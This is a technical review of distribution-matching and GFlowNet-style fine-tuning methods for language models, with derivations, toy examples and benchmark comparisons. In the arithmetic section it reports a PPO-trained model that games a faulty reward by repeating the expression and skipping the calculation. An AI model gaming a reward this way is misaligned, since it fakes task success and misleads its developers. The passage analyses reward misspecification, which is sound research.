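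Training started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a seven-billion-parameter model, and used about 10,000 solvable problems from the Lean Workbook dataset, with 200 held out for testing. It ran for 200 steps, with four proof attempts on each of 128 problems per step. Each problem's normalizing constant was estimated from those four attempts. Estimating it beforehand from 128 samples gave no clear advantage.

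The baselines included GRPO without a KL penalty, GRPO with one (β = 0.1), a GRPO variant that gives extra credit to unlikely correct proofs, and pass@k training, which rewards a group of attempts for containing at least one success. RLOO, ReMax and GPG are other policy-gradient methods. The table gives precision (pass@1), which is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and coverage (pass@256), which is the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

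| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| Pass@k training | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| GRPO, credit for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| ReMax | 69.5% | 84.5% |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| RLOO | 70.5% | 81.5% |
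| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| GPG | 71.8% | 81.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.997 | 72.2% | 83.5% |

Raising α generally increased precision and reduced coverage. GRPO raised the single-attempt success rate by almost 15 points, but the starting model did better with 16 attempts per problem. At α = 0.25, α-DPG improved on the starting model on both measures.

GRPO and α-DPG with α = 0.999 made many medium and hard problems easy, meaning at least 80% of attempts succeeded, but made other problems unsolvable within 256 attempts. α-DPG with α = 0.25 and GRPO with β = 0.1 each made only three problems unsolvable, but they also made fewer medium and hard problems easy. The lemmas used in the proofs also became less varied, with their entropy falling from 4.14 for the starting model to 3.87 with α = 0.25 and to 2.60 with GRPO.

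α-DPG has a much clearer advantage over ordinary GRPO than over methods designed to preserve variety. With 256 attempts, α = 0.25 solved 177 of the 200 test problems, compared with 162 for GRPO, 174 for GRPO with the penalty and 175 for pass@k training. Its leads of two and three problems over the last two methods are smaller than the differences between neighbouring values of α: 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98 solved 172, 163 and 167. Kruszewski and colleagues also tried 13 values of α but only one or two configurations of each baseline, which gave α-DPG more chances to produce a good result.

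Forward KL did better here than in the 2023 comparison, and its coverage was within one problem of the best setting's. The cap on its pseudo-rewards may be one reason for the better result, but the model and task were also different.

Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from one task and one model, and they leave code generation and larger model families to future work. They attribute the loss of diversity to the divergence, although there is also an argument that the target is responsible. They also cannot tell whether the divergence matters because it changes the best reachable policy or because it changes the path of training. To find out, they propose raising α gradually during training. If the final policy kept more diversity than one trained at a high α throughout, the path would matter.

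### Changing the penalty

A developer can also keep ordinary reward maximization and change only the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) replaces the usual KL(π‖a) with either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or KL(a‖π), which is large when the policy becomes unlikely to produce outputs that the reference model produces. In its experiments, both changes improved pass@1 and pass@k, and the trained models also performed well on tasks outside the training domain.

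Changing the penalty also changes the target. For a reward r and the penalty β · KL(a‖π), the best unrestricted policy is

π(y) = β · a(y) / (c − r(y)),

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the toy example at β = 0.5, this policy is correct 81% of the time, compared with 88% for the tilted distribution. Both keep the correct outputs in their original ratios. With a yes-or-no reward, any gain in the variety of correct outputs must therefore come from misspecification or from the training process.

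### Matching rewards within a group

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, add a distribution-matching loss to GRPO. Their method is called DMPO, like the method for diffusion models, but the two are unrelated. For each prompt, it samples a group of G outputs from the policy and compares two distributions over that group:

Target: pᵢ = exp(rᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/β)

Policy: qᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

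Here rᵢ is the reward of output i, and ℓᵢ is its average log-probability per token. Averaging keeps long outputs from getting a low qᵢ just because they have more tokens. The added loss is the mean squared difference between pᵢ and qᵢ. In the main experiments, G was 8, β was 1/15 and the added loss had a weight of 2. The target has no reference model, and the runs used no KL penalty.

Li and colleagues describe this loss as an approximation to forward KL. They chose squared error because the forward-KL gradient contains the factor pᵢ/qᵢ, which can become very large. That problem doesn't arise here because qᵢ comes from a softmax, whose gradient contains a factor of qᵢ that cancels the denominator. The gradient of the forward KL with respect to the logit ℓᵢ is therefore qᵢ − pᵢ.

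The per-token average also changes the distribution the loss matches. Li and colleagues state that at zero loss the policy samples outputs in proportion to exp(r/β), which would be true if ℓᵢ were the log-probability of the whole text. With per-token averages and β = 1/15, zero loss instead requires two 400-token answers whose rewards differ by 0.1 to differ by 1.5 in log-probability per token, which is a factor of e⁶⁰⁰ in total probability. The loss therefore favours higher-reward outputs within each group, but it doesn't train the policy toward the stated distribution.

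The main tests used ten kinds of graph problem, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. These problems have many valid answers, but few are close to the best. The quality score compares each answer with a conventional solver's and counts invalid answers as zero. Li and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 problems, presented as images or text.

| Test | GRPO | GRPO with matching loss |
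|---|---|---|
| Graph problems as images, quality | 38.4% | 43.1% |
| Graph problems as images, valid answers | 55.7% | 61.9% |
| Graph problems as text, quality | 40.1% | 43.9% |
| Six mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy | 42.5% | 44.5% |

On the image problems, a version of pass@k training gave slightly more valid answers (62.7%) but a quality score of only 34.8%. After training on these problems, the matching method averaged 37.1% on seven other visual reasoning benchmarks, only slightly better than GRPO's 36.8%.

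With 16 attempts at each image problem, both methods almost always found a valid answer, but quality reached 58.3% with the matching loss and 51.9% without it. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that their policy still produces a range of good solutions. The result fits that explanation, but the policy could also score higher because its typical answers are better. In the same analysis, the matching method's single-attempt quality is 25.9%, far below the 43.1% in the main results, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

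With the matching loss alone, quality on the image problems was 38.5%, about the same as with GRPO alone. Replacing squared error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence gave 38.6%. Quality also depended on β. It was 43.2% at β = 1/10 and 43.1% at 1/15, but 38.2% at 1/20, where the target concentrates more on the best output in each group. The method needs useful differences in reward within a group; if none of the sampled outputs is valid, for example, there is no correct solution to reinforce.

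## GFlowNet losses and sampling from posteriors

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are policies that build an object step by step and learn to produce each object with probability proportional to a given score. For text, each step adds a token, and the target is the same p(y) = P(y)/Z as in DPG. The loss compares log-probabilities directly, so it can train the policy on texts from any source. Researchers have used it to train language models to sample hidden reasoning from a Bayesian posterior.

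The method comes from the search for new molecules. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) explains why a chemist might prefer sampling molecules to picking the highest-scoring one. A computer model can estimate how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, but the estimate is noisy and leaves out other requirements, such as low toxicity. The highest-scoring molecule may therefore be useless, and a varied set of high-scoring molecules gives more chances of success.

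The term "flow" comes from an analogy with water in pipes. Z units of water start at the empty text, the stream divides at every token, and P(y) units reach each complete text y. When the target is the tilted distribution at β = 0.5, the toy outputs have scores P(y) of 0.74, 1.63, 1.33, 0.25 and 0.25, so Z ≈ 4.19. In the two-token version, y₁ and y₄ begin with A, so 0.99 units pass through A and the rest pass through B. The policy should therefore choose A as the first token with probability 0.99/4.19 ≈ 24%. The flow through a partial text is a sum over all its continuations, which is intractable for real texts, so a practical loss has to avoid computing it.

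### Trajectory balance

Early GFlowNet losses compared flows one step at a time, which made learning slow on long sequences. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed a loss that uses the complete sequence. If the policy matches the target, then π(y) = P(y)/Z, and taking logarithms gives

log Z + log π(y) = log P(y).

The trajectory balance loss is the squared error in this equation:

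L(y) = [ log Z_θ + log π(y) − log P(y) ]².

Z_θ is a trainable estimate of the normalizing constant. For objects such as molecules, which a policy can assemble in many orders, the loss has another term for the order. A language model writes a text in only one order, left to right, so this term drops out.

Suppose the loss is zero for every text. Then π(y) = P(y)/Z_θ for every y. Summing over all texts gives 1 on the left and Z/Z_θ on the right, so Z_θ = Z and the policy is the target distribution. Scores must be positive because the loss contains log P(y). The tilted distribution can therefore be the target, but the filtered model can't unless wrong outputs get a small positive score instead of zero.

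The next table gives log P(y) − log π(y) for three policies in the toy example, with the tilted distribution at β = 0.5 as the target. The loss can be zero for all five outputs only if all the entries in a column are equal, because Z_θ is a single number.

| Output | Reference model | Policy that produces y₂ 80% of the time | Tilted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 2.00 | 2.69 | 1.43 |
| y₂ | 2.00 | 0.71 | 1.43 |
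| y₃ | 2.00 | 2.59 | 1.43 |
| y₄ | 0 | 2.12 | 1.43 |
| y₅ | 0 | 2.53 | 1.43 |

Only the tilted distribution has a constant column, and its value is log 4.19 ≈ 1.43.

A policy can have zero loss on its own outputs without matching the target distribution. The filtered model has log P(y) − log π(y) = 1.31 for all three correct outputs, so with Z_θ = 3.69 its loss is zero on everything it produces. A policy that always answers y₁ also has zero loss on its outputs when Z_θ = 0.74. The loss can show the mismatch only if training also includes the outputs these policies don't produce.

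### The link to reverse KL

On samples from the current policy, trajectory balance follows the same expected gradient as reverse KL, apart from a factor of two. To see this, take the gradient of the loss for one sampled text:

∇L(y) = 2 · [ log Z_θ + log π(y) − log P(y) ] · ∇log π(y).

Now average over samples from π. Since E_π[∇log π(y)] = 0, replacing log Z_θ with any other constant leaves the average unchanged. Choosing the true log Z turns the bracket into log(π(y)/p(y)):

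E_π[∇L(y)] = 2 · E_π[ log( π(y)/p(y) ) · ∇log π(y) ].

Go and colleagues' gradient formula for f-divergences, with f(t) = t · log t, gives the same expectation for the reverse KL, because f′(t) = log t + 1 and the constant 1 averages to zero. Therefore

E_π[∇L(y)] = 2 · ∇KL(π‖p).

Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022) prove this relation for GFlowNets in general in *GFlowNets and variational inference*. They also show that log Z_θ acts as a baseline. Gradient descent moves it toward the average of log P(y) − log π(y), as a running average would. Over samples from the policy, this average is log Z − KL(π‖p), which is 1.07 for the policy that favours y₂.

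With a tilted target, trajectory balance on the policy's own samples is therefore KL-penalized reinforcement learning with a baseline, and is no better at preserving variety. Fawkes and Hartford (2026) note in *f-Trajectory Balance* that training with this loss, like minimizing reverse KL, tends to concentrate the policy on a few highly probable outputs.

### Training on other samples

Any practical advantage of trajectory balance over reverse KL has to come from off-policy training. The squared error is zero at the target wherever the samples come from, so a developer can reuse texts from older versions of the policy, stored in a replay buffer, or sample from the policy at a higher temperature to find unusual texts. Reverse KL can also use off-policy samples, but only with importance weights, which add noise. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) points out that trajectory balance doesn't need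 these weights.

Suppose the toy policy gives y₁ a probability of 0.001, while the target gives it 0.176. If y₁ makes up a fifth of a replay buffer, it appears 200 times as often when training on the buffer as in on-policy training. Each time, trajectory balance multiplies ∇log π(y₁) by a factor of size 2 · log(0.176/0.001) ≈ 10, if Z_θ is accurate. DPG could use the same buffer with a small weight of 0.176/0.2 = 0.88 on y₁, but computing this weight requires the probability of drawing y₁ from the buffer. Trajectory balance doesn't use this probability, so it can also train on texts whose sampling probability is unknown, such as human-written examples.

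The guarantee requires samples that cover every output and a policy that can represent the target. If the policy cannot represent the target, some error always remains, and the mix of samples determines which errors count most. The value of Z_θ also matters in off-policy training. Suppose the policy already matches the target but log Z_θ is too low by 1. Every update then raises the probability of the sampled text. On the policy's own samples these updates cancel on average, but on a replay buffer they pull the policy toward the buffer's contents. In large-scale training, developers usually estimate log Z from a batch of samples instead of learning it.

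Old samples can also hurt in practice. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which several processors generate texts while another trains the policy from a shared buffer. They trained a 410-million-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and varied how often training used the newest samples. The win rate, as judged by a larger reward model, was 67% when 40% of the draws came from the newest samples, 82% at 50%, and 80% at 60%. They conclude that old samples work well as long as training also includes recent ones.

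### Other divergences off-policy

Fawkes and Hartford extend trajectory balance to the other f-divergences. Let Δ = log π(y) − log p(y). Their loss is

L_f(Δ) = ∫₀^Δ [ f′(eᵗ) − f′(1) ] dt.

When the samples come from the policy, the expected gradient of the loss equals the gradient of the chosen divergence. The loss is still minimized at the target if the samples come from another distribution that covers the target. Reverse KL gives the loss Δ²/2, which is half the trajectory balance loss. Forward KL gives e^(−Δ) + Δ − 1, whose slope in Δ, 1 − p(y)/π(y), is DPG's pseudo-reward with the sign reversed. For y₁, which the policy nearly misses, the reverse KL loss is about 13 and the forward KL loss is about 170.

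In a test on a grid with high rewards near its four corners, a sampler trained with the forward-KL loss found all four regions faster than one trained with standard trajectory balance. A sampler trained with an α = 2 divergence, which lies on the opposite side of reverse KL from forward KL, stayed in the first region it found.

Fawkes and Hartford also trained GFlowNets to design molecules. Training with a constant α of 0.75 gave more varied molecules than trajectory balance, while training with a constant α of 1.2 collapsed to a few molecules. Raising α from 0.75 to 1.2 during training gave varied molecules with high rewards. Kruszewski and colleagues had proposed a schedule of this kind to test whether the path of training affects the result. It did in the molecule experiment, at least within the length of the runs, because two runs that ended with the same α kept different amounts of variety.

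The losses also worked for training language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems, even though the training samples came from a version of the policy that was 50 updates old. As in the other experiments, divergences that gave more variety gave less reward.

### Sub-trajectory balance

Trajectory balance computes one error for a whole text, so it doesn't show which tokens caused it. Sub-trajectory balance also computes errors for parts of the text. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) uses a version that suits text because a text can end after any token.

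Let G(s) be the flow through a beginning s, and P(s, end) the score of the text that stops right after s. At the target, the share of the flow that stops at s must equal this score:

G(s) · π(end | s) = P(s, end).

So G(s) = P(s, end)/π(end | s), and the sum over continuations has disappeared. Now take a longer beginning t of the same text. The policy reaches t from s with probability π(t | s), which gives the condition G(s) · π(t | s) = G(t), or

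P(s, end) · π(t | s) / π(end | s) = P(t, end) / π(end | t).

The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides, summed over all pairs of beginnings of the sampled text. A text of 20 tokens has 210 such pairs. The loss doesn't need a separate Z_θ, because Z is the flow through the empty text.

This version needs a score for every prefix of a text, as if the text ended there. A language model's probabilities can provide these scores. Unit tests are less suitable because almost every unfinished program would fail them.

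For text, these losses had a predecessor in reinforcement learning. Path consistency learning (Nachum et al., 2017) trains a policy to maximize reward plus a bonus for entropy (randomness). *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) proves that the path consistency loss equals the sub-trajectory balance loss multiplied by the square of the bonus's weight. In their usual form, the two methods differ when the same object can be built in several ways. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) explains that entropy-regularized methods sample each object in proportion to its score times the number of ways to build it, so researchers had expected them to favour objects that can be built in many ways. A text can be built in only one way, so this difference disappears.

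### Posteriors over hidden reasoning

Hu and colleagues apply the loss to reasoning that a model writes between a question and an answer. Let X be the question, Y the answer and h the hidden reasoning. (They call the reasoning Z, which would clash with the normalizing constant.) The posterior is the distribution of the reasoning given both the question and the answer:

p(h | X, Y) = p(XhY) / Σ p(Xh′Y), with the sum over all possible reasoning texts h′.

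The score p(XhY) is the probability that a language model gives to the question, reasoning and answer as one continuous text. It's easy to compute for any particular h, but the sum below it is a normalizing constant of the usual intractable kind. Since p(X) is the same for every h, the posterior is proportional to

p(h | X) · p(Y | Xh).

Like the others, this target is a reference model multiplied by a weight. The reference model generates reasoning from the question alone, and the weight is the probability that the model then gives the known answer.

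Suppose the five toy outputs are pieces of reasoning. The model gives the right answer with probability 0.9 after y₁, y₂ or y₃, and with probability 0.1 after y₄ or y₅. The posterior given a right answer is (0.18, 0.396, 0.324, 0.05, 0.05), the same as a tilted distribution with β ≈ 0.455. The bad reasoning in y₄ and y₅ keeps 10% of the probability because it sometimes leads to the right answer.

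Training a policy to sample from this posterior amortizes the inference. The policy can take both X and Y as input if the answer is available during use, as when a model fills a gap in a story. If the task is to predict the answer, the policy takes only X and has to generalize from the training questions. It generates several pieces of reasoning, the original model generates an answer after each, and the most common answer is used as the prediction. Developers can also fine-tune the original model on the sampled reasoning, which corresponds to one step of expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables.

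### The 2023 experiments

Hu and colleagues ran five experiments with models of at most 6 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Their training batches mixed samples from the policy, from the policy at a different temperature, and from a replay buffer.

In the simplest experiment, Hu and colleagues prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for a random integer between 0 and 100. The original model produced some numbers much more often than others, and its KL divergence from the uniform distribution was 3.37. GFlowNet training lowered this to 9.75·10⁻⁵. Even a uniform generator would have a divergence of about 10⁻⁴ in a sample of 512,000 numbers, the size used to plot the results, so the remaining error is no larger than sampling noise. PPO, a standard reward-maximizing method, mostly produced valid numbers but left them unevenly distributed, because every valid number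 received the same reward. The gain clearly comes from matching a distribution, but it doesn't require a GFlowNet, since supervised training on uniform random numbers would also work, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

In the second experiment, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) wrote the next sentence after a prompt. The target was a sharpened distribution over whole sentences. Hu and colleagues drew eight sentences per prompt and measured their diversity and the highest probability the original model assigned to any of them. At low temperatures, the trained policy found sentences that were more probable than those from diverse beam search, the best of the search and sampling methods they compared. With five times as many beams, diverse beam search found sentences that were about as probable but less varied.

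The sentence experiment had no baseline that trained a policy with another loss, so we can't tell whether trajectory balance was responsible for the results. Sentences with high probability also aren't necessarily good. The target favours short sentences because a sentence's probability is the product of its token probabilities, and one of the published continuations is just "Please share."

The third experiment used five-sentence stories with the fourth sentence missing. Hu and colleagues trained a policy based on GPT-2 Large on 900 stories and tested it on another 100. GPT-4 rated the coherence of the completed stories from 1 to 5. They averaged 3.4 after GFlowNet training, 2.7 after supervised fine-tuning and 2.4 with prompting alone, while the original human-written stories scored 4.3. The GFlowNet's sentences also resembled the missing ones more closely. GFlowNet training directly rewards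 sentences that make the known ending more likely, which probably explains much of the gain. A method that maximizes the same reward might have achieved a similar gain, but Hu and colleagues didn't test one here.

### Classification with 10 labels

In the fourth experiment, GPT-J classified sentences from film reviews as objective or subjective. The policy wrote a reason of at most five tokens, such as "about a factual event", and the original model then chose a label. The table gives test accuracy for three sizes of training set.

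| Method | 10 labels | 20 labels | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples in the prompt | 61.3% | 61.8% | 65.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.3% | 69.1% | 89.7% |
| GFlowNet | 71.4% | 81.1% | 87.7% |
| GFlowNet, then supervised fine-tuning | 75.2% | 78.7% | 89.9% |
| GFlowNet without a seeded buffer | 64.7% | 68.7% | 77.0% |

With 10 labels, the GFlowNet beat supervised fine-tuning alone by 7 points, and adding supervised fine-tuning after the GFlowNet increased the advantage to 11 points. With 50 labels, the advantage almost disappeared.

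The last row shows how much the result depends on exploration. Before training, Hu and colleagues seeded the replay buffer with candidate reasons they got by prompting the original model in reverse. Without these reasons, the GFlowNet did no better than supervised fine-tuning at 10 or 20 labels and 13 points worse at 50. Voting over ten reasons mattered much less, since removing the vote from the unseeded version lowered accuracy by only another 1 to 3 points.

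The supervised baseline predicted labels directly from sentences, without using reasons. The comparison therefore supports using hidden reasons, but not necessarily sampling them in proportion to their posterior probability. Supervised training on the best reasons in the buffer would have tested the benefit of proportional sampling more directly.

### Arithmetic with 50 demonstrations

In the last experiment, GPT-J had to add and subtract several single-digit numbers, as in 6 − 0 − 4 − 8. The model could call a calculator, but only for two numbers at a time, so it needed to break each problem into steps. Training used 1,000 problems with answers and 50 worked demonstrations, all with three or four numbers.

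| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 demonstrations in the prompt | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet, 50 demonstrations in the buffer | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |
| GFlowNet, 10 demonstrations in the buffer | 58.6% | 52.3% | 20.2% |
| GFlowNet, none in the buffer | 22.6% | 5.8% | 3.4% |

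The GFlowNet with 50 demonstrations did far better than every baseline, including on problems longer than any in training. Without demonstrations in its buffer, it did worse than PPO. Hu and colleagues suggest that finding good reasoning without examples is too hard an exploration problem.

Hu and colleagues attribute PPO's poor result to a faulty reward. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, PPO learned to repeat the expression without calling the calculator. This output has a log reward of −2.39, higher than the −11.72 for the correct steps. They argue that the GFlowNet avoids the problem because it matches the whole distribution instead of collapsing onto one high-reward output.

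Their own figures suggest a different explanation. The log rewards differ by 9.33, so the target distribution makes the useless repetition about 11,000 times as likely as the correct steps. A policy that matched this target would almost never solve the problem, so the GFlowNet's accuracy must come partly from failing to match it. The most likely reason is the buffer, which kept correct demonstrations in the training batches, while PPO trained only on its own samples. Li and colleagues' multiplication model also did better because it failed to match a faulty target.

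### GFlowPO: a posterior over prompts

Off-policy training is most useful when scoring a text takes a lot of compute. *GFLOWPO* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies it to finding good prompts for a language model. One model, the prompt writer, proposes instructions for a task. To score an instruction, a second model has to try it on a set of training examples.

Cho and colleagues begin with a posterior over instructions, in which the weight is the probability that the second model gives to the correct training answers. This probability turned out to predict test accuracy poorly, so they replaced it with a count:

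P(instruction) = (number of correct answers + ε) · a(instruction).

The small constant ε keeps the score positive, and the reference model *a* favours natural wording. The resulting distribution is no longer strictly a Bayesian posterior, but trajectory balance works with any positive score. Training mixes old instructions from a replay buffer with new ones sampled from the prompt writer at a changed temperature. The buffer stores each instruction's count, so the second model doesn't have to repeat its test.

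GFlowPO also changes the text that the prompt writer reads. At each step, it inserts three instructions as examples, two chosen at random from the buffer and one of the best found so far. This changes the reference distribution, and therefore the target, during training.

With seven-billion-parameter Gemma models, GFlowPO's instructions averaged 78.7% accuracy on six text-classification tasks, against 76.0% for the best baseline, which used GRPO. On 24 tasks where the model had to infer a rule from examples, accuracy was 65.0%, against 57.7% for a PPO method. The lead was smaller on grade-school mathematics (94.2% against 93.5%), and GFlowPO scored slightly below the best baseline on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

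Another test on ten text-generation tasks separated the two parts of the method:

| Training samples | Fixed examples | Updated examples |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 74.4% | 78.0% |
| Off-policy | 75.2% | 80.2% |

Off-policy training added 0.8 points with fixed examples and 2.2 with updated ones. Updating the examples added 3.6 points without off-policy training and 5.0 with it, so most of the improvement came from changing what the prompt writer reads. GFlowPO uses varied sampling to search for instructions and keeps the best ones found during training. The final policy doesn't have to match its target, because the user needs only one good instruction.

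## Estimating the normalizing constant in large-scale training

The trajectory balance loss contains a normalizing constant, Z, and each of the thousands of prompts in a large training run has its own value of Z. Developers can train a network to predict these values, estimate each one from a group of answers to the same prompt, or compare answers so that Z cancels out.

### Why each prompt needs its own constant

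With a yes-or-no reward and β = 0.5, the tilted distribution has a log Z of 1.43 for a prompt the reference model answers correctly half the time, and 0.06 for one it answers correctly 1% of the time. If training settled on a shared value of 0.75 for both prompts, even a policy that matched both targets would have an error of −0.68 on every answer to the easy prompt and +0.69 on every answer to the hard one. Each update would raise the probability of whatever answer was sampled for the easy prompt and lower the probability of whatever answer was sampled for the hard one.

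On the policy's own samples these pushes cancel on average and only add noise, but on older samples they distort the policy.

### Learning, estimating or cancelling the constant

Write d(y) = log P(y) − log π(y). When the policy matches its target, d(y) equals log Z for every answer to the prompt.

A network can predict log Z from the prompt. It can apply what it learns from one prompt to others, but it starts from random parameters and gets only a few hundred updates.

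The group estimate needs no extra network, because many reinforcement learning systems already draw K answers to each prompt:

log Ẑ = (1/K) · Σ d(yⱼ).

Suppose the toy policy that favours y₂ produces a group of ten outputs, with y₂ eight times and y₁ and y₃ once each. The value of d is 0.71 for y₂, 2.69 for y₁ and 2.59 for y₃, so the estimate log Ẑ, the mean of d over the ten outputs, is 1.10. The error log Ẑ − d(y) is +0.39 for y₂, −1.60 for y₁ and −1.49 for y₃. Training therefore lowers the probability of y₂ and raises the probabilities of y₁ and y₃.

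The estimate is below the true log Z of 1.43, but this bias disappears as the policy approaches the target. The errors in a group also always sum to zero, so old samples can't all pull the policy toward themselves at once, as they can when a learned constant is too low. (α-DPG also estimates Z from a group, but from the share of answers that pass the check.)

The constant cancels if the loss compares two answers to the same prompt:

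[ d(y) − d(y′) ]².

*Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita, 2026) describes Contrastive Balance, a 2024 method that cancels the constant. With squared errors, the squared difference averaged over all pairs in a group is exactly twice the loss that estimates the constant with the group mean, so the two losses give the same updates apart from a factor of two.

Written out for a tilted target, the group version changes the log-probability of answer yⱼ in proportion to

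(rⱼ − r̄)/β − (ℓⱼ − ℓ̄), with ℓⱼ = log( π(yⱼ)/a(yⱼ) ),

where r̄ and ℓ̄ are the group averages. The first part is GRPO's comparison of rewards within a group, before GRPO divides by their standard deviation. The second part is the KL penalty, and the group averages act as the baseline.

### Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony

Bartoldson and colleagues use the group estimate in Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony (TBA), their March 2025 system that generates answers and trains the model on separate processors. The trainer takes 20 stored answers for each prompt because a larger group makes the gradient less noisy. Comparable methods use about four.

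The mathematics test of TBA started from RhoMath-1B, a one-billion-parameter model that solved 40.3% of the GSM8K test problems after supervised fine-tuning. After 700 TBA updates over 82 minutes, it solved 54.6% on average over three runs. The only baseline with comparable accuracy was VinePPO, a version of PPO that estimates the value of intermediate reasoning steps by sampling. TBA was nearly 50 times faster, although the VinePPO time is an estimate from published step times. A comparison with an asynchronous version of direct preference optimization is a fairer test of the loss. In that comparison, TBA was 1.5 times faster and improved accuracy by 1.8%.

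On Reddit summaries, TBA's gain was almost entirely in speed. It trained about five times faster than asynchronous preference optimization. With a 410-million-parameter model, its win rate was 86%, the same as PPO's, compared with 85% for online preference optimization and 82% for RLOO. All four stayed about equally close to the reference model.

In the mathematics runs, the trainer used answers from the newest batch, which were at most three updates old, for 95% of the prompts it drew. Accuracy was lower when it used more old answers. Bartoldson and colleagues lowered β to 0.004 during training, which multiplies the weight of a correct answer by exp(250), so the tilted distribution is practically the same as the filtered model. Training became unstable near β = 0.003. They didn't test a learned constant, so their results support the system as a whole rather than this way of estimating Z.

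### FlowRL: a learned constant

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, train a three-layer network to predict log Z. Its input is the average of the language model's internal representations of the prompt. For an answer of L tokens, the loss is

w · [ log Z_θ + (1/L) · log( π(y)/a(y) ) − r̂(y)/β ]².

The weight w is the ratio of the answer's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it, limited to a narrow range around 1. The reward r̂ is the answer's reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Zhu and colleagues set β to 1/15 and drew eight answers of up to 8,192 tokens per prompt. They divided the log-probabilities by L because gradients exploded on long answers.

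They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics, and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on code. The mathematics scores are average accuracies over six benchmarks.

| Method | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 32B | LiveCodeBench, 7B | Codeforces rating, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.0% | 22.7% | 30.7% | 887 |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% | 32.8% | 1314 |
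| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% | 35.1% | 1403 |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% | 37.4% | 1549 |

FlowRL had the best average in every column, but it did not score highest on every mathematics benchmark. On AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, the 7B model scored 54.5% with FlowRL and 64.5% with GRPO. FlowRL's higher average came from MATH-500, Minerva and Olympiad problems.

Removing the importance weight w from FlowRL lowered the 7B model's average score from 35.6% to 26.7%. In theory, trajectory balance doesn't need importance weights, so this large drop suggests that FlowRL's training behaves differently from the theory.

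Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains to matching the whole reward distribution instead of maximizing reward. They also prove the gradient relation between trajectory balance and reverse KL for their loss before they divide it by length. That relation gives no reason to expect better coverage than with KL-penalized reinforcement learning.

### Random noise in place of the constant

The Microsoft paper *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether FlowRL's network was useful by replacing its output at each step with a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The 7B model's average accuracy on the six mathematics benchmarks was 36.19% with the noise and 35.61% with the network.

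The gradient relation predicts most of this result. FlowRL trains on answers from the current policy or a recent one, and on such samples an arbitrary constant barely changes the average update. FlowRL's rewards also reduce the need for the constant. Since r̂ averages zero in every group, the group estimate of log Z would be close to zero for every prompt as long as the policy's probability per token stays near the reference model's. The noise is also small, with a standard deviation of 1, compared with 15 for r̂/β within a group.

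The test therefore shows that this network helped little in this setup, but not that trajectory balance works equally well with any constant. With the 32B model, noise scored 44.7% and the network 48.4%. Liu and colleagues describe noise as less stable across benchmarks at this size. The FlowRL scores in both comparisons match the published ones on every benchmark, so they are probably not from new runs, and differences of a point or less could be chance.

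Liu and colleagues also examined FlowRL's public training log. The size of the gradient exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps, starting at step 106, and its median over the other steps was about 1,100. In runs with GRPO and GFlowRL, it never exceeded 6.2. They attribute the large gradients to the learned constant, whose errors can be arbitrarily large. This explanation is plausible, but they don't report gradient sizes for the noise version, which would have tested it directly. FlowRL may have learned despite the large gradients because the training settings they list scale any gradient larger than 1 down to 1.

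### GFlowRL: a group estimate with clipping

GFlowRL replaces FlowRL's network with the group estimate and limits how much any one answer can contribute. Its error for each answer is

g = log Ẑ + (1/L) · log( π_old(y)/a(y) ) − r(y)/β,

where π_old is the policy that generated the answer. GFlowRL clips g to a fixed range, adds the change in log-probability per token since the answer was generated, and squares the result. It also uses an importance weight with an upper limit. The default β is 1/8.

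GFlowRL raised the 7B mathematics average to 40.9%, 5.3 points above FlowRL, and the 32B average to 50.4%, 2.0 points above FlowRL. On code, the 7B model reached 38.6% on LiveCodeBench and a Codeforces rating of 1646. A 14B model reached a Codeforces rating of 2048, compared with 1904 for FlowRL and 1936 for DeepCoder, which used an improved version of GRPO.

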